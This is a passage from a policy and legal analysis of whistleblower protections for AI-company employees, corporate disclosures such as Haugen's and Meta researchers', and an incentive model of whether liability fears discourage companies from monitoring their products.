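### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and lets them disclose information they reasonably believe is necessary to reveal a breach.

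The engineer in San Francisco can use the channel but shouldn't count on the directive's protection, because national courts in Europe enforce it and would have difficulty reinstating someone whom a Californian company had fired in California. An engineer in the developer's Dublin office would be much better protected. The report also has to concern a breach of the AI Act, which doesn't generally ban misleading the public about safety. The engineer would therefore have to report something like a poor assessment of systemic risk, an unreported serious incident or false information given to the Commission.

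### The press

Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 explicitly protects an employee who talks to a journalist, even if people are in immediate danger. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court in California held that Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't either, and ruled against two auditors whom Boeing had fired for giving information to a Seattle newspaper. The First Amendment doesn't protect the employee from a private employer, because it limits only the government.

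European law offers broader protection. It can protect someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to act in time, or immediately if the public is in imminent danger.

| Route | Who is protected | For which subjects | What the person may disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Any California employee | Suspected violations of law | Whatever the manager is cleared to see |
| Anonymous channel | Covered employees, and probably others who report violations | Catastrophic risk or violations of SB 53 | Relevant internal records |
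| Board | As for the channel; less certain for a direct letter | As for the channel | Relevant internal records |
| State attorney general | Any California employee for violations; covered employees for catastrophic risk | Both | Relevant evidence, including trade secrets given in confidence |
| SEC | Employees; anyone may report | Possible securities violations | Relevant evidence, though privileged material is risky |
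| EU AI Office | Workers, contractors and former staff in the EU | Breaches of the AI Act | What is necessary to reveal the breach |
| Press | Almost nobody in the US; some people in the EU | In the EU, mostly breaches that authorities ignored or that pose imminent danger | In the US, safely only what isn't confidential |

### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fill much of the gap below SB 53's threshold. It would protect people who report any violation of federal law related to AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths. It would protect the engineer for reporting the deception or the danger to users, and the investigator in the Tumbler Ridge example would also have a good argument for protection.

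The bill would cover contractors and former employees, and let them report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or someone inside the company. A person who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department made no final decision within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. No contract could waive these rights or force the person into arbitration first. The bill wouldn't protect leaks to the press or offer a financial reward.

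Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. It was referred to the Senate's health and labour committee the same day, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, lists no progress since. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

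### Exit agreements and confidential evidence

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing their vested equity. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Within days of the report, OpenAI said that it would not take back anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the promise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to equity.

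That July, a group of whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to give up whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators. If so, the agreements would have been hard to reconcile with Rule 21F-17. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

A non-disparagement clause can ban accurate criticism based entirely on public information. A confidentiality clause is narrower, and OpenAI didn't withdraw its confidentiality obligations in 2024. Companies have legitimate secrets, such as a model's weights or the prompts that defeat its safeguards. But thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in a June 2024 open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns about risks that weren't yet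 illegal.

Employers still enforce confidentiality. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Whether or not those dismissals were justified, they may discourage colleagues from copying a dashboard.

Since 2016, federal trade-secret law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer could therefore give the classifier's error rates to the attorney general, but would have no such immunity for giving them to a reporter.

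Disclosing users' conversations is harder to justify. The dashboard may link to chats in which people describe suicide attempts, and those people never agreed to let their chats be used as evidence. The engineer can usually avoid disclosing the chats by reporting the rate, the dates it covers, the classifier version and the name of the system that holds them. An authority with legal power to demand the chats can then get them under proper safeguards. Taking more than necessary also weakens the engineer's legal position. In 2017 a federal judge in California allowed a bank's former internal auditor to argue that whistleblower law excused his copying of confidential files, some of which contained customers' information, but did not decide whether he had taken too much.

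### The developers' own policies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI published it in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. In the policy, OpenAI offers an anonymous hotline, bans retaliation and tells staff they can go to government agencies.

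Anthropic made narrower promises in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risk. Staff could anonymously report suspected breaches of the framework, and the company promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, had acknowledged that July that Anthropic had put such clauses in some severance agreements, and said the company wouldn't enforce them against people with safety concerns.

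xAI's risk framework of August 2025 mentioned employees' right to take imminent threats to public safety to the government. Google and Meta have published codes of conduct that ban retaliation for reporting misconduct, but these cover the whole company and weren't written for AI safety.

For the engineer with the self-harm dashboard, OpenAI's policy would be the most useful of these, because it covers suspected misconduct generally. A misleading self-harm rate might not have breached Anthropic's 2024 framework. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice now promise to tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year. None of these documents offers protection to an employee who gives internal records to a newspaper.

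### Disclosures that cited a particular statement or record

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, took many of the steps the engineer in the example might consider. In 2021 she copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to the SEC, Congress and the Wall Street Journal. Her SEC complaints compared specific public statements with specific internal records.

Facebook had said publicly that it found about 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it. An internal document estimated that it acted on as little as 3% to 5% of the hate speech on the platform. Both figures could be right, because the first is a share of the hate speech Facebook removed and the second is a share of all the hate speech on the platform. But a reader who saw only the first figure could have badly misjudged how well the system worked.

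Her documents also exposed a clearer discrepancy. Facebook had told its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its moderation, that it used a special review system for prominent accounts in only a "small number of decisions". The system covered 5.8 million users in 2020. The board concluded that Facebook hadn't been fully forthcoming, and the company admitted that its wording could seem misleading.

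The best-known finding was weaker than many headlines suggested. According to an internal slide, Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that on 11 of 12 issues, more of the struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The reply doesn't make the finding harmless, but it means the figure applies to a smaller group. Anyone leaking a dashboard should first check which group its percentages describe.

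Haugen's disclosures had large political effects. Facebook paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram within two weeks of the first articles, and state attorneys general opened an investigation. But four years later, the SEC had announced no case based on her complaints.

In September 2025, several current and former Meta researchers gave Congress documents about children's safety in virtual reality. One of them, Jason Sattizahn, said a teenager in Germany had told researchers in an interview that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in Meta's virtual reality. Sattizahn said a manager had ordered the recording and notes deleted. Meta called the allegations a "false narrative" built from a few examples and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since 2022. The company tried to limit Sattizahn's later testimony about its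 lawyers.

A dated interview and an alleged order to delete it are specific enough to investigate, but they don't show how common such approaches were. The evidence is best used to challenge statements about Meta's research. Proving a statement about prevalence false would require other support. The researchers made their claims public by testifying to a Senate subcommittee, which gave them more protection than a leak would have.

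### Coxon and Robinson

Two resignations in the autumn of 2026 drew enormous attention but revealed no false safety figure. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Associated Press, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He left two months before his stock options would have vested (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, 2026), which makes a financial motive less likely.

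Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the competitive pressure on them, though he didn't call it fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

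Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and that developers coordinate checkpoints for more capable models. Perez notes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day. The timing suggests that the resignation added pressure, but Coxon doesn't deserve all the credit, because 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies had already called in July for the ability to slow development deliberately.

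David Robinson led the safety reports for 12 launches during his three and a half years at OpenAI, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he called the company's culture broken. He said OpenAI releases models, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. He argued that this approach guarantees periodic failures, and that those failures are growing as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants, with layers of redundancy, and said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping reactors or aircraft safe.

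Robinson's most relevant point for system cards is that the industry's measures of how well models match human values are "coarse". That is a reason to doubt the figures' precision, but he doesn't allege that OpenAI published a number it knew to be wrong. A plaintiff could call him to testify about how the company prepared its reports, but couldn't prove a false statement with the criticisms quoted from his essay. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it is improving real-time monitoring to catch concerning behaviour earlier in training.

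## Whether fear of creating evidence discourages monitoring

Companies have a reason not to look for faults, because plaintiffs could obtain the findings and employees could leak them. An AI developer might measure less if it fears that the rates on its monitoring dashboard could reach a jury. There is good evidence that legal risk changes what companies write down. There is much less evidence that it stops them from measuring, and none of that evidence comes from an AI developer.

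A company can avoid knowledge at several points. With the engineer's self-harm dashboard, the developer could decline to build the classifier, or run it but never have anyone work out the rate. An analyst could work out the rate but report it only aloud in a meeting, or write a full report that the company keeps to itself. These choices do different amounts of damage, though people who complain of suppressed research often treat them as the same. Somebody who has heard the rate in a meeting can still fix the safeguard, while a company without a classifier may not know that it needs fixing.

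### A model of the incentive

Suppose a serious fault exists with probability p. If it exists and nobody at the company finds out, the company expects to pay U in liability, so its expected cost without monitoring is p × U.

Monitoring costs m and finds an existing fault with probability d. A company that finds the fault can fix it at a cost of F, which leaves some liability R for harm that has already happened. It can also leave the fault alone and expect liability of K, which is higher than U because juries can punish a company for knowingly ignoring a danger. The company will choose the cheaper option, so its expected cost with monitoring is:

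m + p × (1 − d) × U + p × d × (the smaller of F + R and K)

Monitoring pays if this is less than p × U, which simplifies to:

p × d × (U − the smaller of F + R and K) > m

Let p = 0.2, d = 0.8, U = 50, K = 90, R = 10 and m = 2, with the amounts in millions of dollars. If the fix costs 20, finding the fault saves the company 50 − (20 + 10) = 20. The chance of finding a fault is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the expected gain is 3.2, which exceeds the monitoring cost of 2. If the fix costs 35, finding the fault saves only 5. The expected gain is then 0.8, and the company is better off not monitoring. Monitoring breaks even when the fix costs 27.5.

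The extra liability for a known fault, K, affects neither result. Fixing the fault is cheaper than paying 90 in both cases, and the company with the expensive fix declines to monitor because the repair would save it so little. K can never change the decision in this version of the model. A company that would save money by fixing the fault will fix it and never face K, and if fixing would save nothing, monitoring isn't worth paying for, however small K is.

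Fear of creating evidence starts to matter when the monitoring data has another use. Suppose the data is also worth 4 to the company because it helps improve the product.

| Cost of the fix | Liability if known | Other value of the data | Total gain from monitoring | Does the company monitor? | Would it fix a fault it found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 | 0 | 3.2 | Yes | Yes |
| 35 | 90 | 0 | 0.8 | No | Yes |
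| 60 | 50 | 4 | 4.0 | Yes | No |
| 60 | 90 | 4 | 0.8 | No | Yes |

The last two rows differ only in the liability for a known fault, and users are exposed to the fault in both. When that liability is 50, the same as for an unknown fault, the company monitors and finds the fault but does not fix it. When it is 90, the company would fix the fault if it found it, so it chooses not to monitor.

The model therefore predicts that companies will avoid looking for problems that are expensive to fix, especially those connected with what makes the product popular. For example, a company would be less likely to look for a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users than for a bug that an engineer can fix in an afternoon.

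### What the model leaves out

Monitoring can create damaging records even when there is no fault, because many flags are false. Suppose that in 5% of cases without a fault, monitoring leaves a misleading record that costs 30 in court. The expected cost is 0.8 × 0.05 × 30 = 1.2, which would cancel the net benefit in the first row of the table. But good records can also help a developer show that it was careful.

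U, the expected liability for an unknown fault, also isn't fixed. A court may decide that a careful developer would have monitored, and users, journalists or employees may find the fault before the developer does. If U were 60, monitoring would save the developer money even with a fix that costs 35.

The model treats the company as one person, but the people who make these decisions don't bear all the consequences. A product manager with a launch next month may prefer not to know about a fault that would cost the company a lot of money in three years. A company lawyer may get blamed for a damaging document but get no credit for preventing an accident.

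Harm to users enters the model only if the company expects to pay for it. A fault could cause 200 in damage but cost the company only 50, because most injured people never sue. The developer may therefore see monitoring as a waste of money even when its benefit to the public far exceeds its cost.

### Zuckerberg's email

The best record of executives considering whether to study harm at all comes from Meta. On 15 September 2021, the day after the Wall Street Journal reported on Haugen's documents about Instagram and teenage girls, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, emailed his senior managers. He wrote that recent events had made him consider whether to change the company's approach to research on social issues. The email became public in February 2026 through New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, although he had put "privileged and confidential" in the subject line.

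Zuckerberg wrote that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff" and that its approach had "worked surprisingly well for them", according to *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, Digitpatrox's repost of an article in The Verge. He thought YouTube was deliberately avoiding looking for problems, while Twitter and Snap might lack the resources for such research. He also complained that Meta's platforms looked worse because it reported more child sexual abuse material than other companies. His complaint had merit, because a company that searches harder finds more, and outsiders who see only the count can't tell whether a higher number reflects a bigger problem or a better search.

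Zuckerberg's account of Apple was partly wrong. AppleInsider objects that Apple's messaging app does let users report spam, that Apple had studied how to detect abuse material, and that a private messaging service is a poor comparison for a public social network. But the email is useful mainly as evidence of how he saw the incentives, and he clearly believed that companies that studied less got less criticism.

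His executives were less tempted. Javier Olivan, a vice-president, replied that leaks would continue but that trying to understand the problems was "the responsible thing to do". He suggested limiting the work to problems clearly correlated with using Meta's products, though finding such a correlation itself requires research. David Ginsberg, another vice-president, largely agreed with Olivan.

A few days later Guy Rosen, who led Meta's work on platform integrity, circulated a list of options. The mildest was to centralise the teams that studied sensitive topics, so that the company could control access to their work. The most drastic was to disband those teams and hire outsiders when necessary. The executives recommended centralising. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, was due to testify to Congress and warned that announcing the change afterwards would make it look as if he had been hiding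 something. Meta announced it before he testified.

Hughes and Swift (2026), in *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show*, describe Zuckerberg as asking whether Meta should stop researching mental-health harms. That is a fair reading of his question, but Meta continued the research with restrictions. In the published passages of his email, Zuckerberg writes about leaks and hostile press coverage and doesn't mention lawsuits. Restricting access to a report also fits a concern about leaks better than one about lawsuits, since it makes the report harder to leak but doesn't protect it from legal discovery.

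### The study Meta stopped

In 2020 Meta's scientists worked with Nielsen, a survey company, on a study called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others. School districts suing Meta described the study in a November 2025 court filing, citing internal documents obtained in discovery. Their lawyers allege that after these results Meta called off further work and dismissed the findings as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), one staff researcher said the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another worried that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes.

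Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. He has also argued that it showed only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better without it. This objection has some force, because participants know whether they have given up Facebook, and anyone who has read that it makes people miserable may expect to feel better. But that flaw is a reason to design a better study, and it doesn't explain why Meta would withhold the first result.

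Meta took part in a better study that year. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that academics ran with Meta before the 2020 American election, with about 35,000 participants. Some gave up Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and the others for one. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram, both small effects. Project Mercury therefore does not show that Meta had stopped all research on the question, though these results took almost five years to appear.

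The school districts' lawyers also allege that Meta told Congress it couldn't quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Tech Oversight Project's *Bombshell Emails Expose Meta’s Laissez Faire Sex Trafficking Policy, Lies to Congress* (2025), a press release from a group that campaigns against big technology companies, calls the answer a lie. Project Mercury alone doesn't make clear that Meta lied, because its finding was about Facebook users in general, not teenage girls.

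This is also a weak example of fear of litigation, because the study took place before Haugen's leak and before the school districts sued. If the allegations are true, Meta was worried about its reputation. The lawyers separately allege that Meta blocked tests of safety features that it feared would slow its growth, which would be a commercial motive.

### Legal review of research at Meta

Former Meta researchers say the company's lawyers became much more involved after Haugen's leak. Jason Sattizahn, a former virtual reality researcher there, told senators that anyone studying a sensitive subject had to get a lawyer's approval for plans, data and reports (*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). He said Meta controlled which questions researchers could ask and had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them.

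Sattizahn gives the most direct example of a company choosing not to measure something. In his survey of people using Meta's headsets, 44% reported some harm in the previous three weeks. Much of it was mild, with 39% of users reporting rudeness. But 47% of the women said the harm had caused them anxiety or stress, compared with 23% of the men. Sattizahn says Meta then removed the questions about psychological and emotional harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know.

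Cayce Savage, the only researcher assigned to study young people's use of the headsets, gave a similar account in her written answers to the senators, *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025). She wrote that lawyers refused to let her investigate what harm children were experiencing, edited survey questions and reports, and decided who could read them. They never let her do research with children under 13, even though she was working on a project to lower the minimum age for the headsets from 13 to 10, so she read public app reviews instead. A colleague at Facebook once gave her a thorough document about the bullying of children, then asked her not to tell anyone where she got it.

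Meta denies much of this. The company says its lawyers offer advice and never edit results, that research leaders choose the studies, and that the changes after 2021 were meant to make research more accurate. It says it cancelled one of Savage's projects, a study of ways to estimate users' ages, because it was already developing parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates. Savage replies that the parental controls had come out before Meta approved the study. Lawyers also have legitimate reasons to be cautious about research on children, since privacy law restricts what a company can collect from them.

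Savage says a lawyer told her explicitly that the new process was meant to "mitigate risk" to Meta, while her research managers said it would protect researchers if their work leaked. Serino, reporting for PBS, quotes the researchers' statement that the lawyers wanted to "establish plausible deniability". If a court accepted this evidence, it would show that one large company measured less because of legal risk. But the researchers don't claim that Meta stopped studying safety, and Sattizahn's survey is one of the studies it allowed.

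### What the verdicts and the settlement taught other companies

Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026, and the company's internal research was part of the evidence. New Mexico had accused Meta of failing to disclose what it knew about addiction and the sexual exploitation of children. The New Mexico jury watched a recorded interview in which the state's lawyers questioned Zuckerberg about internal messages, dating back to 2008, on "problematic" use. Lee (2026), in *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*, reports that he objected to the word "addictive". Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg downplays Meta's own research in New Mexico child safety trial* reports that he played down many of the researchers' documents.

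The lawyers also asked why he had lifted a ban on Instagram filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. He replied that the anecdotes he had heard weren't clear evidence of harm. A defendant can give that answer much more easily if its researchers never studied the filters.

Meta had to pay New Mexico about $375 million in civil fines, and a judge ordered it to pay another $567 million to reduce the harm to young people in the state. In Los Angeles, a jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who blamed Instagram and YouTube for her anxiety, depression and distorted body image. The jury found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had been negligent and failed to warn users. Both companies have appealed.

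The states' main case against Meta settled on 26 August 2026, in the second week of trial in Oakland, California. Reports gave different totals for the settlement, mostly because they counted different payments.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $12.19 billion | What Meta must pay the states over ten years |
| $17.1 billion | The maximum for those states, if other platforms accept similar terms and payments |
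| About $18 billion | The maximum including Texas, which negotiated separately for up to $1 billion |

Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) divides the middle figure into up to $16.7 billion for the main lawsuit and $459 million for other privacy claims. Legal fees add $75 million. Meta described the deal as about $12.7 billion in unconditional payments and $5.3 billion in conditional ones, according to Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* (2026). These total $18 billion, so Meta probably included Texas.

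The number of states varied for the same reason. The $17.1 billion settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to the Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026). Texas brings the number of states to 48, and Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* reports that the other two, New Mexico and Florida, stayed out.

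Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability, and the agreement still needed a judge's approval when the parties announced it. It would also bar Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

The settlement's guaranteed payments average about $1.2 billion a year, or 2% of Meta's 2025 profit. Fortune (2026) calculated that the settlement equals roughly 27% of that profit by comparing ten years of payments with one year of earnings. Meta had estimated that losing at trial could cost it as much as $1.4 trillion, because the states were seeking penalties multiplied by the number of young users. Meta's shares rose about 2% on the day of the settlement.

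An executive at another company could easily conclude that Meta suffered for having studied its users, but juries don't give reasons, so it is impossible to say how much of either verdict came from Meta's research. The school districts' lawyers made far more detailed allegations against Meta than against Google, TikTok or Snap, which suggests that a company with fewer damaging documents is a harder target. But Google was also found negligent in Los Angeles, even though YouTube, according to Zuckerberg, had avoided attention by not looking for problems. The plaintiffs in these cases have succeeded by attacking how the products work, and anyone can examine a feature like infinite scroll without internal documents.

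### How lawyers changed the reporting of cyberattacks

The most systematic evidence comes from cybersecurity. After a data breach, a company usually hires specialists to find out how the attackers got in. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in this work, including lawyers, investigators and insurers.

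Research has found that after a cyberattack, lawyers often take charge of the investigation so that attorney–client privilege will cover its results. The lawyers may tell the investigators not to recommend improvements, and they limit who at the company can see the findings. Increasingly, they ask for no written report. The company's security staff can then struggle to learn what went wrong, and insurers can't work out which defences would have prevented the attack.

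The lawyers were responding to court decisions. In 2020 a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on a breach that had exposed the data of about 100 million people. Courts made similar orders in 2021 against Clark Hill, a law firm, and Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores. After these orders, companies were safest if investigators did not put their findings in writing.

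Interviews can't show exactly how common these practices are, or how many later breaches they caused. But these interviews are good evidence that fear of discovery suppresses written findings, because the interviewees are the people who give and follow the instructions. The interviews are much weaker evidence that the same fear stops companies from investigating. Every American state requires companies to notify people whose personal data was stolen, so companies have to find out whose data it was. AI developers have few comparable duties to find out whom their models have harmed, which could make it easier for them to skip the investigation as well as the report.

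### The 6D effect

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, sees a benefit in the fear of creating evidence. In his 2023 blog post *The 6D effect* (short for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangers"), he argues that a single written warning can make a company much more careful. If an employee emails a manager about a risk that later injures someone, the plaintiff's lawyers can find the email in discovery and prove that the company knew. A company that anticipates this has a strong reason to deal with the risk now.

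In the model, suppose an engineer tells a manager in person about a fault. Fixing it would cost 60 and leave 10 in remaining liability, for a total of 70. If nobody can prove the conversation took place, the company expects to pay about 50 in liability for leaving the fault alone, so it doesn't fix it. If the engineer sends an email instead, that expected liability rises to 90, and the company would rather fix the fault.

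Casper recognises that the same pressure discourages people from writing things down. A manager who understands the danger of emails will ask engineers to phone instead. Casper cites a legal guide that teaches "safe communication" to avoid creating "bad documents". He advises employees to insist on discussing dangers in writing, and safety-focused companies to adopt policies that require it.

His examples don't support the idea equally well. The Ford Pinto case does because Ford's own tests counted against the company. The fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people and led to a large settlement in 2023, is a weaker example. Residents had published fire-safety warnings on a blog, so some of the most important warnings didn't depend on legal discovery. He also writes incorrectly that *Hardwick v. 3M*, a lawsuit over long-lasting industrial chemicals, ended in a ruling against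 the company. A court had only allowed the case to proceed as a class action, and a federal appeals court threw it out in November 2023.

Even without an email, the engineer can testify about the conversation to prove that a manager knew. A company that trains its staff not to write down dangers may also look worse to a jury than one with an embarrassing email. Both limit how much a company can gain by avoiding written records. But a dated message is still better evidence than a memory of a meeting five years ago, particularly if the engineer still works for the company and wants to keep the job.

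Some restrictions on what employees put in writing have an innocent purpose. Engineers speculate, and proving in court that an alarming guess was wrong can be expensive. A sensible policy would ask engineers to state what they know and how sure they are. A policy that keeps the subject out of email altogether also prevents accurate warnings from becoming evidence against the company.

### What AI developers have done

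No public evidence shows that an AI developer has dropped or weakened production monitoring because it feared creating evidence. None of the lawsuits against OpenAI has produced an internal message showing this, and neither Coxon nor Robinson alleged it when they resigned. Meta also develops AI models, but the documents and testimony about its research concern social networks and headsets.

The closest evidence comes from the search monopoly case against Google, in which Judge Mehta wrote that the company had "trained its employees, rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". This is stronger than most evidence on the subject because it is a court's conclusion about a leading AI developer. But it concerns what employees wrote about competition, and Google has since published unflattering results about its own models.

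WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's possible economic harms, and that an economist had left after complaining that the team was drifting towards advocacy. OpenAI said it had expanded its economic research. Even if the complaint was justified, the company was apparently protecting its image, and economic forecasts aren't monitoring data.

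Developers' behaviour since the lawsuits began mostly counts against the claim that fear of creating evidence discourages monitoring. OpenAI released its estimates of users in distress two months after the Raine family sued, and later published its failed forecasts and GPT-6 Astra's poor safety work while facing dozens more suits. It also measures and reports how often its models encourage emotional reliance. Under the theoretical model, a company would avoid studying this sort of problem because the behaviour may help keep people using the product.

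Developers also need the data to improve their models and stop abuse. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic decided to require 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even though this kept text that a plaintiff might later demand and deterred customers in banking and medicine. A company worried mainly about legal discovery would be unlikely to have chosen that policy.

This evidence is limited because developers choose what to publish. A company could release many uncomfortable findings and still avoid one that would seriously harm it in court. Rates for a whole service are also relatively safe to disclose, because they don't show what anyone at the company knew about a particular user. The newer systems that send developers only a category and a severity rating will leave them with less evidence, but business customers' demands for confidentiality are enough to explain those systems.

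### Which kinds of avoidance the evidence supports

| What the company avoids | Best evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Sattizahn's account of the deleted survey questions | Specific, but it comes from one company, which disputes the researchers' claims |
| Analysing | Meta's alleged decision to end work on Project Mercury | Weak on motive, and Meta blames the method |
| Writing down | The interviews on cyberattacks, and Mehta's finding about Google | Strong, though neither concerns AI safety |
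| Publishing | Meta's internal studies of Facebook and Instagram | Strong that Meta kept them private; bad press explains it at least as well as lawsuits |

The strong evidence on writing does not apply neatly to production monitoring. A security investigator can describe a breach by telephone instead of writing it down, but a classifier creates a record every time it scores a conversation. A developer that wanted to avoid a damaging document would therefore have to keep anyone from calculating a rate from those scores. It could do this without an explicit order by assigning the analyst to other work. That would leave much less trace than deleting a report, and a plaintiff would have trouble distinguishing it from an ordinary staff shortage.

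## Rules that would make monitoring safer for the company than ignorance

In the incentive model, a company whose repair would cost $35 million gains only $0.8 million from monitoring that costs $2 million, so it prefers not to monitor. Lawmakers could change this by raising the company's cost of not knowing or lowering its cost of knowing. They could also give the company less choice by requiring it to report what its products do or by protecting outsiders who investigate them. Versions of these rules have applied to lenders, hospitals, pilots and carmakers for decades, with mixed results.

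### Making ignorance expensive

Suppose courts routinely treated a developer as knowing whatever ordinary monitoring would have shown, and this raised U, the expected liability for an undiscovered fault, from 50 to 80. A discovered fault would still cost the company 45 (35 for the repair and 10 for harm already done), so each discovery would save 35. With a 0.16 chance of discovery, the expected gain is 5.6. Monitoring would be worth its cost to the company at any U above 57.5.

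An American court reasoned in much this way in 1932, and *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) applies the case to AI. Tugboats had lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts could have warned them about. Tugs commonly had no working receiver, but the court found fault anyway because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo. By the same logic, a developer that already runs classifiers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour couldn't excuse not having a cheap twenty-first by pointing out that its competitors don't have one either.

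IAPP's *AI vs privacy* quotes Rebecca Slaughter, a former member of the FTC, arguing that regulators should see self-testing as a strong sign of good faith and "a lack of self-testing as indifference".

Courts may wrongly punish companies for faults nobody could have found. Raising the penalty, U, doesn't help in such cases. If no known monitor can detect the fault, the chance of detection, d, is zero, so the company gains nothing from monitoring. Hindsight makes this mistake more likely, because almost any monitor looks obvious once a lawyer knows what went wrong.

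Courts can reduce this risk by asking whether a known kind of monitor would have caught the fault, and by being more lenient with a company that monitored but missed it. The gain of 5.6 assumes that the company pays 80 even for the one fault in five that its monitoring misses. If it paid 80 for failing to monitor but only 50 for an honest miss, the gain would rise to 6.8, so this fairer rule would also give the company a stronger incentive to monitor.

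A company might still satisfy the rule with monitoring that finds very little. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which "strategic overlooking" let serious safety problems persist despite formal compliance. A court would have to examine what a monitor could detect, which is harder than checking that one existed.

### Protecting lenders that test themselves

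Lawmakers can instead reduce R, the liability that remains after a company finds a fault and fixes it. With U back at 50, cutting R from 10 to 0 raises the gain from 0.8 to 2.4, just above the cost of monitoring. This incentive is much weaker, because it changes the decision only for repairs costing between 27.5 and 37.5, whereas raising U to 80 changes it for repairs costing up to 57.5. Companies with cheaper repairs would have monitored anyway, so the cut only benefits them at the expense of people they have already harmed.

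American lenders have had this kind of protection since the 1990s. *Fair Lending* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, suggested reducing the legal risk for lenders that test themselves for discrimination in good faith and correct what they find. Congress created a privilege for such tests the same year, and the Federal Reserve Board (1997) wrote detailed rules to match the housing department's.

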